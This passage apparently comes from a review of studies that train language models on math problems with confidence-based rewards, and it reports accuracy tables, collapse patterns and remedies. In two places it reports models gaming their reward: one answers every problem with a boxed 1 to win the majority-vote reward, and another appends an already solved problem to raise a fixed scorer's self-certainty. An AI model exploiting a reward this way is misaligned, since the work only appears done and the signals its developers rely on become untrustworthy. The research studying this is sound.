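In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the most direct version of the idea. Their reward was $\frac{1}{n}\log p(s)$, which equals minus log-perplexity. They trained five models on the same 7,500 MATH problems for up to 80 steps of 128 problems each. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

| Model | Start | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps | 80 steps |
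|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 70.4% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 62.1% | 62.9% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2% | 61.9% | 63.7% | 65.5% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | collapsed | | | |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 57.9% | 53.4% | 49.4% | collapsed |

Only the model specialized in mathematics was still improving at the end of training. Two others improved and then declined, one to below its starting score. The instruction-tuned model got worse from the start, and Qwen2.5-3B broke down within 20 steps. Rewards based on token entropy and self-certainty produced similar patterns, with most of the gains in the first 20 steps.

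Zhang and colleagues' results for self-certainty conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who report that Qwen2.5-3B stayed near its peak accuracy over two passes through the data. Both groups used the same model, training problems and penalty strength, but Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on MATH500 peaked at 58.3% and fell to 45.4% by step 80. Differences in software or other training settings may explain the conflict and, if so, the method is sensitive to them.

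Much of the early gain came from format. With self-certainty as the reward, the number of Qwen2.5-3B's answers on MATH500 that were both correct and in the required format rose from 260 to 288 in 20 steps. The number of correct answers in any format hardly changed, going from 291 to 289. By step 40 it was down to 261. (The paper gives 235, apparently because it swapped the totals for right and wrong answers in that row.)

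Shorter solutions helped as well. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B sometimes found the right answer but kept checking it until it reached the limit of 3,072 tokens, so it never wrote a final answer. Training with self-certainty for 80 steps reduced this checking, and words such as "but", "wait" and "check" fell from 5.4% to 3.4% of the model's output. This agrees with Ozaki and colleagues' finding that phrases about checking are associated with lower confidence.

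A model that checks too little also makes mistakes. One problem is to find the remainder when a polynomial is divided by $x^2-1$. The correct answer is $-13x+3$. Qwen3-1.7B solved it correctly after 40 steps of training with the entropy reward. After 80 steps it still chose a sound method and reduced every power correctly, but it added $5x+7x-12x-8x-5x$, got $-5x$, and answered $-5x+3$ without checking the sum.

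Zhang et al. argue that confidence rewards work best on models that start with high entropy, because they have more uncertainty to reduce. But He et al. compared base models with fine-tuned versions from the same family and found that the base models collapsed sooner, despite starting with higher entropy. High entropy may leave more room for quick gains in formatting without making a model's preferences more reliable.

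### What the outputs look like after a collapse

The form of the reward affects how outputs degrade. Zhao and colleagues found that rewarding total log-probability, which favors short texts, rapidly shortened Qwen2.5-3B's solutions and lowered its accuracy. Rewarding average log-probability instead made Qwen2.5-1.5B's solutions too long, because adding predictable text raises the average.

He and colleagues saw the same two failures in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution produced very short answers, while rewarding low perplexity or low token entropy produced repetition. Rewarding self-certainty or agreement with the majority answer worked longest. The researchers also varied the temperature, batch size, penalty and number of samples, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. The most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps,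 or roughly four passes through 17,000 problems.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied the majority-answer reward in more detail. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a reward of 1 if it reached the most common final answer and 0 otherwise. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 mostly competition-style problems, its accuracy on held-out tests at first rose as fast as it did when an answer key determined the reward. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about twice its starting level, and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with a boxed 1, surrounded by incoherent text.

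The reward jumped when accuracy collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same answer to every problem earns the highest reward, because its answers to each problem always match. This failure doesn't require low perplexity. The tokens before the boxed answer were nearly random, but the reward depended only on that answer.

Such a collapse can happen because the same parameters produce the answers to all the problems, so an answer rewarded on some problems can spread to the rest. On hard problems, always answering 1 may be easier to learn than finding the solution. If training only sharpened each problem separately, every problem would keep its original majority answer, and accuracy would settle near the starting model's majority-vote score.

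He et al. isolated the sharpening by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, with negative log-perplexity as the reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it started with, right or wrong. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

They also trained the model on six problems where the highest-reward solution was usually wrong, and it then learned to solve two other problems. They take this as a sign that sharpening can help on unseen problems. This evidence is weak because the two test problems were the same two that had changed from wrong to right in the first experiment, so they were known to respond well to sharpening.

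### Ways to avoid the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so stopping there kept most of the gain. This method requires a small set of known answers.

A second remedy is to keep the target answers fixed during training. In another experiment, Shafayat and colleagues stored the starting model's majority answers and rewarded solutions that matched them, so the model could no longer earn a reward by changing the majority answer. Training became much more stable, with about the same accuracy.

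Keeping the scoring model fixed doesn't work as well. When Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with the unchanged starting model, the model being trained learned to exploit the score after about 100 steps. It added a second, already solved problem to the end of each solution, which raised the average score while accuracy collapsed. The model can't pad a stored final answer in this way.

Training on easier problems also delayed the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues used the third of the DAPO problems on which the starting model's samples agreed most often, which can be selected without an answer key. Accuracy held up over three passes through these problems and reached about the same level as training with an answer key on the full set. The right answer was probably already the most common one for most of these problems. The average reward also soon reached about 0.9 out of 1, so further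 changes to the model could add little reward.

Very small training sets seem safe for a similar reason. In He and colleagues' tests with the majority-answer reward, training on 32 or 128 problems for 600 steps caused no collapse, while training on 512 or more did. Once all the samples for a problem agree, they earn the same reward, and training on that problem no longer changes the model. A larger set keeps supplying problems on which the samples disagree.

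A model can therefore be trained on a single test set without its answers. In a study by He and colleagues that used 40 AMC problems this way, accuracy rose and then held steady, both on those problems and on AIME 2024. The benefit over voting may be small, though. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on test sets and then took a majority vote over 32 samples, the improvement over the same vote without training was limited.

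Training on a small set of problems can improve accuracy even when the rewarded answers are wrong. He and colleagues also trained on 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was wrong on nearly all of them, and accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. The model can't have learned right answers from these rewards, so it more likely improved by formatting its answers better or writing more concise solutions.

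*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and programming after training on one unlabeled example for about ten steps. The researchers pretrained their own 7-billion-parameter model on data they had checked for contamination, so the gains don't depend on the model having already seen the test problems.

Confidence rewards can also prepare a model for training with an answer key. After Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for one pass with self-certainty and then one with an answer key, it scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with the answer key. But averaging the two learning signals throughout training gave 63.2% after one pass, slightly below the 63.6% from the answer key alone.
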